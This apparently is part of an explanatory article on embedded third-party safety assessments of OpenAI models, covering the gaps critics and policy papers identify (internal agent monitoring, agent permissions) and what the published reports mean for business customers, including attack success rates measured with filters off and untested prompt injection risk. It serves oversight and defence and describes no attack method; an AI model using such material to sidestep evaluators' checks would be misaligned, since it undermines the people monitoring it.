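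Limited access can still produce useful findings, as the summer pilot did. But the November agreements omit some important subjects. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, warned that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

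GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper by Charnock and other researchers, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least quarterly. It says the assessments should cover at least model alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and those agents' permissions and security controls. The six-week and four-month pilots at OpenAI are not continuous. They cover alignment and parts of monitoring, but none focuses on agents' permissions.

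### What reaches ordinary customers

These arrangements give ordinary customers published reports but no extra access. A company that uses GPT-5.6 Sol for its email assistant cannot ask for the "railfree" version. The verified-access programmes open to customers relax some refusals but do not expose the model's internals.

A customer reading one of these reports should check which version of the model the evaluators tested, which safeguards were on, how long they had and what the developer could remove. A high attack success rate with the filters off shows what could happen if the filters fail, but it does not predict the rate in the customer's application. The reports may help a customer choose between models or decide which behaviours to test for. Since none of the four OpenAI assessments focuses on prompt injection in customers' applications, the company with the email assistant still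 has to test for that itself.
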